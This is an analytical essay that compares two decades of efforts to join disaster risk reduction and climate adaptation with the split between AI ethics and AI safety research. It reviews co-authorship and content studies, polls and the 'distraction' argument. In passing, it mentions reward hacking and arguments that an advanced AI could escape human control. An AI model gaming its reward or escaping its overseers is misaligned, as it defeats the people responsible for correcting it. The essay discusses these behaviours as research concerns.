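# What the integration of disaster risk reduction and climate adaptation suggests for work on present and catastrophic AI risk

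## The two pairs of communities and how integration is judged

Disaster risk reduction (DRR) is work to prevent disasters and limit their damage. It covers hazards of all kinds, including floods, storms, earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. Climate change adaptation (CCA, or adaptation) is adjustment to actual or expected changes in climate, such as heavier rainstorms and slowly rising seas. The two protect many of the same people, and a single embankment can serve both, but they developed with separate international agreements, funds, vocabularies and ministries. Governments, aid donors and UN agencies have spent about twenty years trying to join them, with mixed results.

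Work on AI risk has split in a comparable way. Present-harm work is research, advocacy and regulation aimed at harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and surveillance. Catastrophic-risk work aims to prevent very large or irreversible harm from advanced systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) proposes shared research programmes and venues for the two groups. Disaster and climate officials have already tried such measures, along with joint funds, joint plans and merged agencies, and have left a record of the results. Integration here means any lasting arrangement by which two communities share definitions, rules, money, organisations or tasks, whether or not they merge.

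### Disaster risk reduction

*Disaster risk reduction* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), gives the aim as preventing new risk, reducing existing risk and managing the risk that remains. The institutions behind this modern formulation began earlier, with war and emergency relief.

According to PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), a United Nations survey, the idea of civil defence emerged after the bombing of civilian areas in the First World War. The British Home Office established a Civil Defence Service in 1935, and the United States created an Office of Civilian Defense in 1941. Planners turned to nuclear attack after 1945, to floods, earthquakes and storms after the Cold War, and to terrorism in the 2000s. The US government brought its civil defence agencies together in the Federal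 Emergency Management Agency in 1979 and moved that agency into the new Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. PreventionWeb describes a sector that has survived all these changes and defends its own interests and agenda along with national security, which anyone proposing to merge it with another field has to take into account.

The international side of disaster risk reduction grew out of humanitarian relief. The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on individual earthquakes and hurricanes through the 1960s and created a Disaster Relief Office in 1971. According to UNDRR's own history, the office's mandate already included studying and preventing disasters, but prevention became the main theme only in the 1990s, which the Assembly designated the International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction.

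Colombia shows why the emphasis moved. In 1985 a volcano threatened the town of Armero. Scientists had prepared hazard maps, and the authorities warned the residents but did not evacuate them. About 20,000 of the town's 29,000 people died. Four years later the country created a national system for disaster prevention and response. *Disaster Risk Reduction, Climate Change Adaptation and Their Linkages with Sustainable Development* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2023) divides the wider history into periods focused on disaster management in the 1990s, risk management in the 2000s, and resilience (the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it) in the 2010s.

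DRR practitioners mostly work on present and near-future risks, which they estimate from past events and local knowledge. This works well for hazards with a long record but badly for others. For example, Venton and La Trobe (2008), in *Linking climate change adaptation and disaster risk reduction*, a paper for the relief charity Tearfund, write that people often rebuild houses after a flood without considering earthquake risk unless an earthquake has struck in recent memory.

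### Climate change adaptation

Adaptation came out of climate science and treaty negotiation. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science, and in 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Adaptation was at first a minor theme compared with cutting emissions. It later received more attention, partly because emissions policy was making so little progress.

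The IPCC defines adaptation as adjusting to the current or expected climate, either to limit harm or to benefit from the change. Disaster work has no counterpart to the second aim. A warmer climate may raise crop yields in some cold regions, and a farmer who switches crops to profit from this is adapting without preventing a disaster.

Adaptation specialists start from projections, so they look decades ahead. The effects that concern them are often hard for local people to notice because averages shift slowly. Venton and La Trobe add that these specialists have tended to work from the top down, starting with the international treaty, whereas disaster managers have long insisted on starting with the community. The treaty, the UNFCCC, did little to connect the two groups. It asks for special attention to developing countries prone to natural disasters, but Mitchell and van Aalst (2008) point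 out in *Convergence of Disaster Risk Reduction and Climate Change Adaptation* that the concepts of hazard and disaster risk do not appear in the treaty's text.

### Where the two fields overlap

Mitchell and van Aalst wrote their review for the UK's Department for International Development, and later work on integration draws heavily on it. Their central diagram shows disaster risk reduction (DRR) and climate adaptation as overlapping fields. Both cover the management of climate risk, including weather extremes such as floods, droughts and storms. DRR alone covers geophysical hazards such as earthquakes and volcanoes, while adaptation alone covers long-term adjustment to changes in average climate, including beneficial ones.

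The size of the overlap between disaster risk reduction and climate adaptation depends on whether one counts disasters or deaths. Mitchell and van Aalst cite an estimate that climate hazards cause about two thirds of disasters, and Wen and colleagues give a later figure of more than 80 percent of disasters from natural hazards. Wen and colleagues also put the death toll of all recorded disasters from 2000 to 2019 at about 1.23 million. More than a third of those deaths came from two geophysical events that climate adaptation does not address: the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 227,000 people, and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which killed about 222,500. A disaster agency that focused entirely on climate would therefore neglect some of the deadliest disasters.

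Scholars also disagree about how to draw the diagram. Some treat adaptation as one process within DRR. Wen and colleagues reject this because the two differ in scope and emphasis even where they overlap. The diagram supports their view, since disaster managers have not traditionally dealt with slow change in average conditions.

Venton and La Trobe compiled a comparison of the two fields, acknowledging that it involved some generalisation. Mitchell and van Aalst later adapted it, and the table below condenses their version. The row on ministries comes from the text of their review.

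| | Disaster risk reduction | Climate change adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | All types | Climate-related only |
| Origin | Humanitarian assistance after disasters | Scientific theory |
| Main concern | The present: existing risks | The future: uncertain and new risks |
| Local and traditional knowledge | A basis for resilience | Possibly insufficient for risks nobody has yet experienced |
| Traditional focus | Reducing vulnerability (how easily people are hurt) | Physical exposure (who and what is in the way) |
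| Tools | Full range, many well established | Limited range, still in development |
| Usual ministry | Interior or similar | Environment |
| Political interest, 2008 | Low to moderate | High |
| Funding, 2008 | Ad hoc, often insufficient | Sizeable and growing, though short of the need |

Some rows are more out of date than others. *Assessing Progress on Integrating Disaster Risk Reduction and Climate Change Adaptation* (Mitchell, van Aalst and Silva Villanueva, 2010) raised the rating for political interest in DRR to "moderate" and noted widespread trouble in delivering adaptation money. It also found that the two communities' time horizons were converging, as disaster managers looked further ahead and adaptation planners started from present-day weather.

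The split between ministries has lasted, with local variations. OECD's *National approaches to increased coherence in climate change adaptation* covers Ghana, Peru and the Philippines. The environment ministry leads on adaptation in Ghana and Peru, and a separate Climate Change Commission leads in the Philippines. In all three countries, different bodies coordinate disaster work. The order of political standing can reverse, however. Peru and the Philippines suffer frequent natural hazards and had built stronger institutions for DRR than for adaptation, while Ghana had put more of its effort into adaptation. The 2008 ranking probably fits the climate negotiations and donor capitals of the time better than it fits countries with frequent typhoons and earthquakes.

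Some disaster specialists thought that adaptation experts treated climate as the main driver of risk and overlooked the social causes of vulnerability, above all poverty. They feared that a joint agenda would do the same. Adaptation experts found that disaster managers ignored long-term change. Both concerns had merit, and a case from Bangladesh shows the danger of relying on past experience alone. Engineers there had designed flood defences for floods of a certain size. The defences were also poorly maintained, and in 1999 they trapped the water and prolonged the flood. Venton and La Trobe use the case to argue for closer collaboration, though better maintenance might have helped as much as better climate data.

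### The two AI communities

The two AI communities can also be told apart fairly well by what they work on, where they came from, how far ahead they look, and which institutions house them.

Present-harm AI work deals with systems already in use. Its research community, often called AI ethics, draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its members usually trace harm to the society around the system as well as to the code, since data and institutions carry old inequalities into new decisions. Their remedies therefore include regulation and giving affected people a say in design, as well as engineering. *Gender Shades*, a well-known 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned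 men.

Catastrophic-risk AI work looks ahead to systems more capable than today's. Roytburg and Miller trace its research community, often called AI safety, to writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape their control. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good and that ranks the prevention of human extinction very high. The project that turned these worries into an engineering programme was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. It set out five research problems:

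- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job;
- supervising systems whose work is too extensive for people to check in full;
- letting a system explore safely while it learns;
- keeping it reliable in conditions unlike those of its training.

Neither AI community has a ministry, as disaster and climate officials do. For present-harm work, the closest equivalents are the existing regulators that handle discrimination, consumer protection and data privacy. For catastrophic-risk work, they are the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. Universities and companies do much of the research on both sides, and both communities complain that too little money goes into making AI harmless.

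In outlook, present-harm work resembles DRR and catastrophic-risk work resembles adaptation. In each pair, one side reasons from recorded harm and attends to who is vulnerable, while the other reasons from theory and projection about conditions nobody has experienced. The complaints each side makes about the other are also similar across the pairs. Critics of catastrophic-risk work make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that attention to speculative disasters takes resources from harms already happening. Engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes in a model. The pairs differ, however, in the size and speed of the events each side deals with. Disaster managers handle earthquakes that kill tens of thousands of people in minutes, while much of the change that adaptation planners handle is slow and survivable. In AI, the community that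 looks furthest ahead is also the one concerned with the largest and most sudden losses.

The labels "ethics" and "safety" fit only roughly. *Concrete Problems* belongs to the safety tradition, yet its running example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Researchers on both sides want to see how opaque models work, though one side calls this transparency and the other interpretability.

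Roytburg and Miller used keywords to classify conference papers and their authors as safety, ethics or mixed. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 2,328 (51 percent) were mixed. That figure probably overstates the overlap, because anyone whose score was not purely safety or purely ethics counted as mixed, and only 9.5 percent of the papers combined the two vocabularies. The terms "present-harm" and "catastrophic-risk" describe the aim of a piece of work, and one person may do both kinds.

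### Four tests for an integration strategy

Officials have announced the integration of DRR and adaptation many times, and an announcement is a poor guide to what followed. Four questions help to tell one strategy from another:

1. Practice: did the strategy change what people did, and not only documents?
2. Resources: did it move money or staff?
3. Durability: did it outlast its first project, donor or champion?
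4. Protection: is there evidence that harm fell or that protection improved?

The practice test comes first because paper commitments are so common. Mitchell, van Aalst and Silva Villanueva read the self-assessments that governments filed in 2009 on the Hyogo Framework, the UN disaster agreement of the time. More than 80 percent of the countries reported institutional commitments to integration but no comprehensive strategies and plans. In a study reported in 2007, researchers looked at projects on the ground in Mexico, Vietnam and Kenya and found no concrete evidence of systematic integration in activities, coordination or fundraising. Reorganisation can also change little in practice. By 2008 the World Bank had moved its climate and disaster teams into the same vice-presidency, but Mitchell and van Aalst still found little day-to-day contact between them.

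Changes in funding and staffing are harder to fake than a declaration of integration. In October 2009 a forum in Stockholm produced a high-level communiqué that committed its signatories to integrated support for adaptation and DRR. The 2010 review found that few donors had integrated their support, but less than a year had passed, so this is better evidence of the communiqué's first effects than of its eventual ones. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, went further under a World Bank-backed programme. It moved responsibility for coordinating risk management from the ministries of environment and internal affairs to a new unit in the president's office.

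Such a unit also shows why durability needs a separate question. A donor's programme created it, and that programme may end or a later president may have other priorities. Short funding cycles make this a general problem. The World Bank's own evaluators found that the Bank had put much of its work on reducing vulnerability into emergency recovery loans, which staff had to prepare quickly and which ran for only three years.

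Better protection is the purpose of integration and the hardest result to show. Losses depend on the weather as well as on policy, so a quiet decade or a single cyclone can mislead people about whether a policy works. The records are also patchy. In Guatemala, according to a Red Cross figure that Venton and La Trobe cite, small local events outstripped the official disaster data by nearly 80 times. Evidence of better protection, such as earlier warnings or houses on higher ground, often has to stand in for evidence of fewer deaths. Work on catastrophic AI risk must always rely on such indirect evidence, because no such disaster has yet occurred and nobody can count the ones a safeguard prevented. Protection against present harms is easier to show, since an auditor can measure a program's error rate before and after a change.

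These tests were devised for this comparison and don't come from a published framework. Another author might weigh them differently or add a test of fairness. There is little precedent to follow, because comparisons between climate and AI governance seem rarely to draw on disaster and adaptation work. Emissions treaties and the IPCC are the more familiar models.

Land-use planning in the Philippines shows how the tests work. National guidelines and laws push local governments to plan for disasters and climate change, and according to the OECD, 748 of the country's 1,634 cities and municipalities had integrated the two in their land-use plans in 2018. On the test of practice, this is a partial success. A land-use plan can determine where people build, so it carries more weight than a policy statement, but the figure covers plans, not what was built, and more than half of local governments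 had not integrated the two even in their plans. The local disaster councils provide better evidence of changed behaviour. People the OECD interviewed said these councils often champion climate work, for example by showing communities maps of the risk from rising seas.

The results for resources are mixed. Where the councils are strong, the same staff serve both purposes, but many local governments lack money and trained people, and those they have often leave. Durability looks better because national law sets the duty to plan, which therefore doesn't end with a donor's project, although compliance remains weak. The OECD provides no evidence on protection, since it does not report whether towns with integrated plans lost fewer lives or homes than towns without them.

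## How divided AI research is and what the dispute is about

The division between the two AI communities is harder to see than the one between disaster and climate officials, who usually work in different ministries, because many members of the AI communities work in the same universities, publish at the same conferences and study the same models. Two research teams have tried to measure the gap, one by tracing who writes papers with whom and the other by examining how far papers in each field take up the other field's ideas.

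### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The search returned many irrelevant papers (in a trial, its false-positive rate for ethics was 56 percent), so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 matches and discard those mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. To study collaboration, they linked each pair of the 4,564 repeat authors who had written a paper together.

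They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations join two authors from the same camp. The camps are similar in size, so random pairing would have made the figure about half.

Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated the mixed authors, who make up about half of the network. Their figures for safety researchers (73.5 percent), ethics researchers (68.2 percent) and everyone together (83.1 percent) fit exactly if the calculation has only two groups, with no third one for mixed authors. They cannot simply have left the mixed authors out, because a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never have written a paper together. The joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp. If so, the 83.1 percent figure sorts people by the camp they lean toward, and many people in each camp also work on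 the other's subjects.

The method itself also creates some of the sorting. Authors are labeled based on their papers, so coauthors, who share at least one paper, tend to get the same label. Shuffling the labels at random, one of Roytburg and Miller's significance tests, does not remove this effect.

They also measured how many steps separate two researchers, where each step leads from one person to a co-author. Among pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled on the same network. The gap is real but modest, and distance between the camps explains only part of it. Within five steps were 23.6 percent of safety pairs but only 15.0 percent of ethics pairs, so ethics researchers were, on average, harder to reach from one another than from safety researchers. At seven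 steps, the difference between cross-camp pairs and pairs within a camp was small enough to be chance.

Roytburg and Miller put most weight on their finding that contact between the camps depends on a fragile handful of brokers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, sat on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains between the camps. Their own baselines weaken this conclusion. When the camp labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so almost any division of the same authors into two groups would have given a similar result. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1 percent's share of the chains to zero, but it did the same in both random comparisons. Most of the concentration arises because a few prolific AI researchers write with a great many others. A scheme that relied on these people to join the two communities might still work, but it would be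 vulnerable on the test of durability because it would lose its connections when they moved on.

Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, since researchers read, cite and argue with people they never write with. The 12 conferences leave out journals, preprints, company reports and blogs, where much catastrophic-risk work first appears.

### Four ways of treating the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyses the content of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything the field's two main conferences published from 2018 to July 2025. Safety research has no comparable conference, so the 1,780 safety papers, which also run to July 2025, come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

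They gave a language model, OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna, the full text of each paper where they had it and asked for two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score runs from 1 for a paper that never addresses the other field to 4 for one that makes the other field's positions its central topic. The integration score runs from 1 for a paper that works wholly within one field to 4 for one that builds a framework serving both. They use "integration" to describe the content of a single paper, not a lasting arrangement between communities. They count a score of 3 or more as high and sort the papers into four modes by whether each score is high or low.

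| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the papers the model could process in full. Coexistence means covering the other field's topics alongside one's own without discussing its positions, as when a conference runs separate fairness and alignment tracks. Confrontation means rejecting the other field's framing outright. Some ethics papers, for example, argue that fears of losing control of AI rest on overestimating how well deployed systems work. Bridging means looking for common ground while stating openly where the fields disagree. A typical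 paper applies a safety technique for teaching a model human preferences to the ethical question of whose preferences it should learn.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some use in every mode. Confrontation can expose whose evidence a field treats as authoritative, coexistence lets a broad coalition face regulators without first resolving its disagreements, and disengagement keeps people on technical work. They recommend bridging only for research problems. They leave open whether the communities themselves can or should come together, partly because separate lines of enquiry have value.

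AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to confront the other field. They were also more likely to leave it out entirely, as 75 percent of ethics papers never referred to safety research, while 60 percent of safety papers never referred to ethics. Most references in either direction were passing mentions.

The 95.4 percent figure is easy to overread because it doesn't measure motive, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. A paper on a new way to spot corrupted training data may have no reason to discuss the dispute. Most papers in most sciences ignore neighbouring fields, and the study has no baseline, such as the rate at which ethics papers discuss some third field, to show whether this silence is unusual.

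The small counts are also uncertain. To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored all 172 papers that it had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 that it had called disengaged. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever scores differed and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not an independent check. The sample of 100 is also too small to rule out a low miss rate among the more than 3,300 papers that the model called disengaged. A miss rate of 2 percent would mean about 67 more cross-field papers, more than the whole bridging group, but it would hardly change the larger finding that deep engagement is rare.

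The few papers that bridge the two fields overlap more on values than on engineering. About 31 percent of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with 10 percent of disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness, meaning a system's resistance to attack or unusual inputs, while 20 percent of disengaged papers do. The fields still share engineering problems, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and malicious use, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five areas for joint research.

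### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave unclear

Researchers have often presented the dispute as one about time. In 2018 Seth Baum described the field as split between "presentists", who favored attention to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who favored attention to AI that might transform the world. A year later Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote of two seemingly separate communities. All three hoped to reconcile the sides.

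Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels made this harder. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for several things at once, sometimes within a single definition. One guide to AI policy work defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions on which researchers can differ:

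- Capabilities: does the work concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: does it concern well-understood problems or speculative ones?
- Extremity: does it concern harm on any scale or mainly very large harm?

Each is a matter of degree, and the answer to one does not settle the others. Today's systems can have effects that last for generations, for instance if automated decisions entrench inequality or routine data collection changes what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that researchers may have neglected such effects because they fit neither label.

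The labels also lead people to answer arguments their opponents did not make. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey showing that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on timing. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the problem in 2016 was important and likely to be useful.

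The terms "near-term" and "long-term" also imply judgements. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, note that "near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will last for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" flatters people who work on controlling AI, and may also be inaccurate, since they think loss of control could do serious harm within a decade.

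*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the boundary even harder to defend by arguing that harms from existing systems can make other threats to human survival more likely or harder to manage. If this is right, concern about catastrophic risk is a reason to care about present harms. The paper proposes mechanisms for the link but does not estimate its strength, so it cannot settle how much effort each kind of work deserves.

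Disaster and climate planners have an easier version of this problem, because a flood this year and a flood in 2060 are the same kind of event and better drainage helps with both. Future AI systems may differ in kind from present ones, and researchers disagree about how much of today's protective work would carry over to them.

### The two charges

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who worked on present harms replied that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored damage the industry was already doing.

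Their reply is one form of the distraction argument, which assumes that money, expertise and political attention are limited. *Nature* made this argument in an editorial that year, quoted at length in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk. A UK House of Lords committee also said that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers. But the committee accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks and noted the lack of early-warning signs for them, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports.

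Bristow and colleagues report that some critics also question the motives behind talk of extinction, saying it makes AI products sound powerful, helps companies recruit and draws regulators' attention away from what those companies are doing. Bristow and colleagues also report that catastrophic-risk researchers sometimes deny having the larger share of resources.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and finds a weak point in each step. One step is that such talk has increased hype and investment. The order may well be the reverse, with ChatGPT bringing in the money and the money then raising fears about fast development. Even if the talk did increase investment, it would not follow that present harms got less attention. The step about technology executives is harder to dismiss, because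 executives who resist regulation and ask to police themselves could draw attention away from present harms. But companies also worry openly about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which would be odd if they wanted those harms forgotten. These objections show that the argument needs evidence of cause and effect, but not that distraction has never happened.

Catastrophic-risk researchers make the opposite charge, that present-harm work overlooks the greatest potential losses. As Bristow and colleagues summarise their reasoning, AI capabilities are growing unpredictably, and nobody has a method that guarantees an advanced system will have goals compatible with human ones. If such a system escaped control, the loss could include everyone alive and all later generations. On this view, working only on biased algorithms would do little to prevent such a catastrophe, and even a low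 probability of one justifies a large effort.

Critics answer that the probabilities have no evidence behind them, and some doubt that anyone can work productively on a machine that does not exist. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. AI systems have advanced greatly since then, which weakens the comparison, but it is still unclear what today's work can achieve.

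Some of this disagreement is about facts. Bristow and colleagues think the root difference may be how likely each side thinks it is that AI will escape control, which also affects how urgent the problem looks and which rules seem proportionate. The disagreement is also about values, since much catastrophic-risk work aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, while much present-harm work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Joint research can narrow a disagreement about probabilities, but it cannot settle whether society owes more to the worst-off today or to people not yet born, so any lasting arrangement between the communities has to work despite that disagreement.

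### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. In each, some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

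Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely the outcomes were and how serious they would be. Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to threaten humanity by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had read.

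One result did support the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third study was larger and had every participant rate every statement. It found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which chance could easily explain. The experiments are good evidence against a strong effect on individuals, at least right after a single reading, but they did not test the effect of years of coverage.

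*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as proof that the claim of distraction is untrue. But they measured worry, and a person can worry about two things at once, whereas grant money and parliamentary hearings spent on loss of control are not available for discrimination in hiring. Officials also listen to companies, donors and expert advisers, so they could neglect present harms even while the public remained concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI that seems human, also concludes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

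Voters can also worry about AI without making it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered US voters by the magazine *The Argument*. Of these, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. This suggests that a rise or fall in concern is weak evidence of what a legislature will spend its time on.

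Finding out whether catastrophic-risk advocacy has displaced work on present harms would require budgets, hearing schedules and staff lists from before and after interest in extinction surged in 2023. It would also require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, because interest in AI as a whole grew in the same period. Catastrophic-risk advocacy might take a larger share of a growing budget and still leave present-harm work with more money than before. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that displacement has probably not occurred. The effective altruism movement has a stake in the answer, as do the critics who assert the opposite.

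### What the public and researchers worry about

Polls in 2026 show that Americans are uneasy about AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

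Many people worry about human survival, but the share depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, compared with 84 percent for misinformation and 83 percent for personal privacy. The two survival results are not directly comparable, because Quinnipiac asked what AI *could* threaten and YouGov asked what any technology *will* do.

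The Quinnipiac poll also asked which worried people more, and 52 percent picked humans using AI to harm humanity while 33 percent picked autonomous AI agents. Both research communities are concerned about misuse by people, so this result favours neither. A much larger share, 86 percent, wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, a measure that present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates could both endorse.

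This agreement may not last. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. In 2026 the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent. If catastrophic risk becomes a partisan subject, one or both of the research communities could lose support in Congress by cooperating.

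Fear of extinction also does not seem to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on it have failed to produce lasting public engagement, but that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This gives catastrophic-risk advocates a practical reason to cooperate with present-harm groups. Those groups may reasonably ask whether the advocates would keep cooperating once they had the public's attention.

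Few AI researchers name either camp's best-known issue as their main worry about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to a survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked what single thing about AI worried them most, 3.4 percent of respondents named existential risk and 4.5 percent named bias, the best-known subject of AI ethics. More named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1).

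O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should focus on risks that already clearly concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their figures do not justify such a firm choice. They put alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0) and disempowerment (1.0) in separate categories, so up to about a tenth of respondents may have had a related fear in mind. Respondents also named only their single greatest worry, so their answers don't show what else worried them. In an earlier survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher could consistently give the median answer and still worry more about fraud. Both surveys predate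 2025, and AI capabilities have advanced greatly since.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent exercise that put both communities' concerns on one scale. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of them had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business went on as usual. Even with pragmatic precautions, five still had a more than 10 percent chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. This list includes both communities' concerns partly because the definition of catastrophe covered financial losses above 100 billion dollars as well as more than a million deaths. The experts may therefore have had very different events in mind when they rated unemployment and dangerous capabilities.

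## Shared definitions of risk and joint scientific assessments

Disaster and climate specialists also defined the same words differently, including their most basic terms, and they eventually resolved much of this problem by writing a scientific assessment together.

### Shared words with different meanings

For a study by the German Committee for Disaster Reduction, researchers questioned 43 experts from 14 countries about linking disaster risk reduction and climate adaptation. *Addressing the Challenge* (Birkmann, von Teichman and colleagues, 2009) began with a list of terms that both fields used but understood differently.

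The most troublesome term was "vulnerability". For disaster specialists it meant the conditions that make a community easy to hurt and slow to recover, such as poverty or flimsy housing. In the IPCC's 2007 assessment it meant those conditions combined with the size and speed of the climate change a place faced, a combination that disaster specialists would have called "risk".

Under the definition used in disaster risk reduction, a poor inland town that already floods but whose weather is expected to change little is more vulnerable than a rich port where the sea is rising fast. Under the IPCC's 2007 definition, the port might be more vulnerable, so a donor who asked each field for the most vulnerable places could receive two different lists.

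"Mitigation" was more confusing because its two meanings hardly overlapped. Disaster managers used it for measures that limit the damage from a hazard, such as embankments and building codes. In climate policy it means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or increasing the amount that forests and other sinks absorb.

Vietnam's national policy used the vocabularies of both disaster risk reduction and climate adaptation. In November 2007 its prime minister approved a strategy for natural disaster prevention, response and mitigation, under the agriculture ministry. In December 2008 he approved a climate change programme, under the environment ministry, which covered adaptation and also mitigation, here meaning cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The climate programme never mentions the disaster strategy, although both deal with typhoons and floods. The disaster strategy lists specific hazards and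 relies mostly on structures such as dykes, while the climate programme is vague about which hazards to expect. Birkmann and colleagues found that the language gave the impression of two separate sets of problems. Having separate ministries probably contributed at least as much to this division as the wording did, since officials who want to cooperate can usually work out what the other side means.

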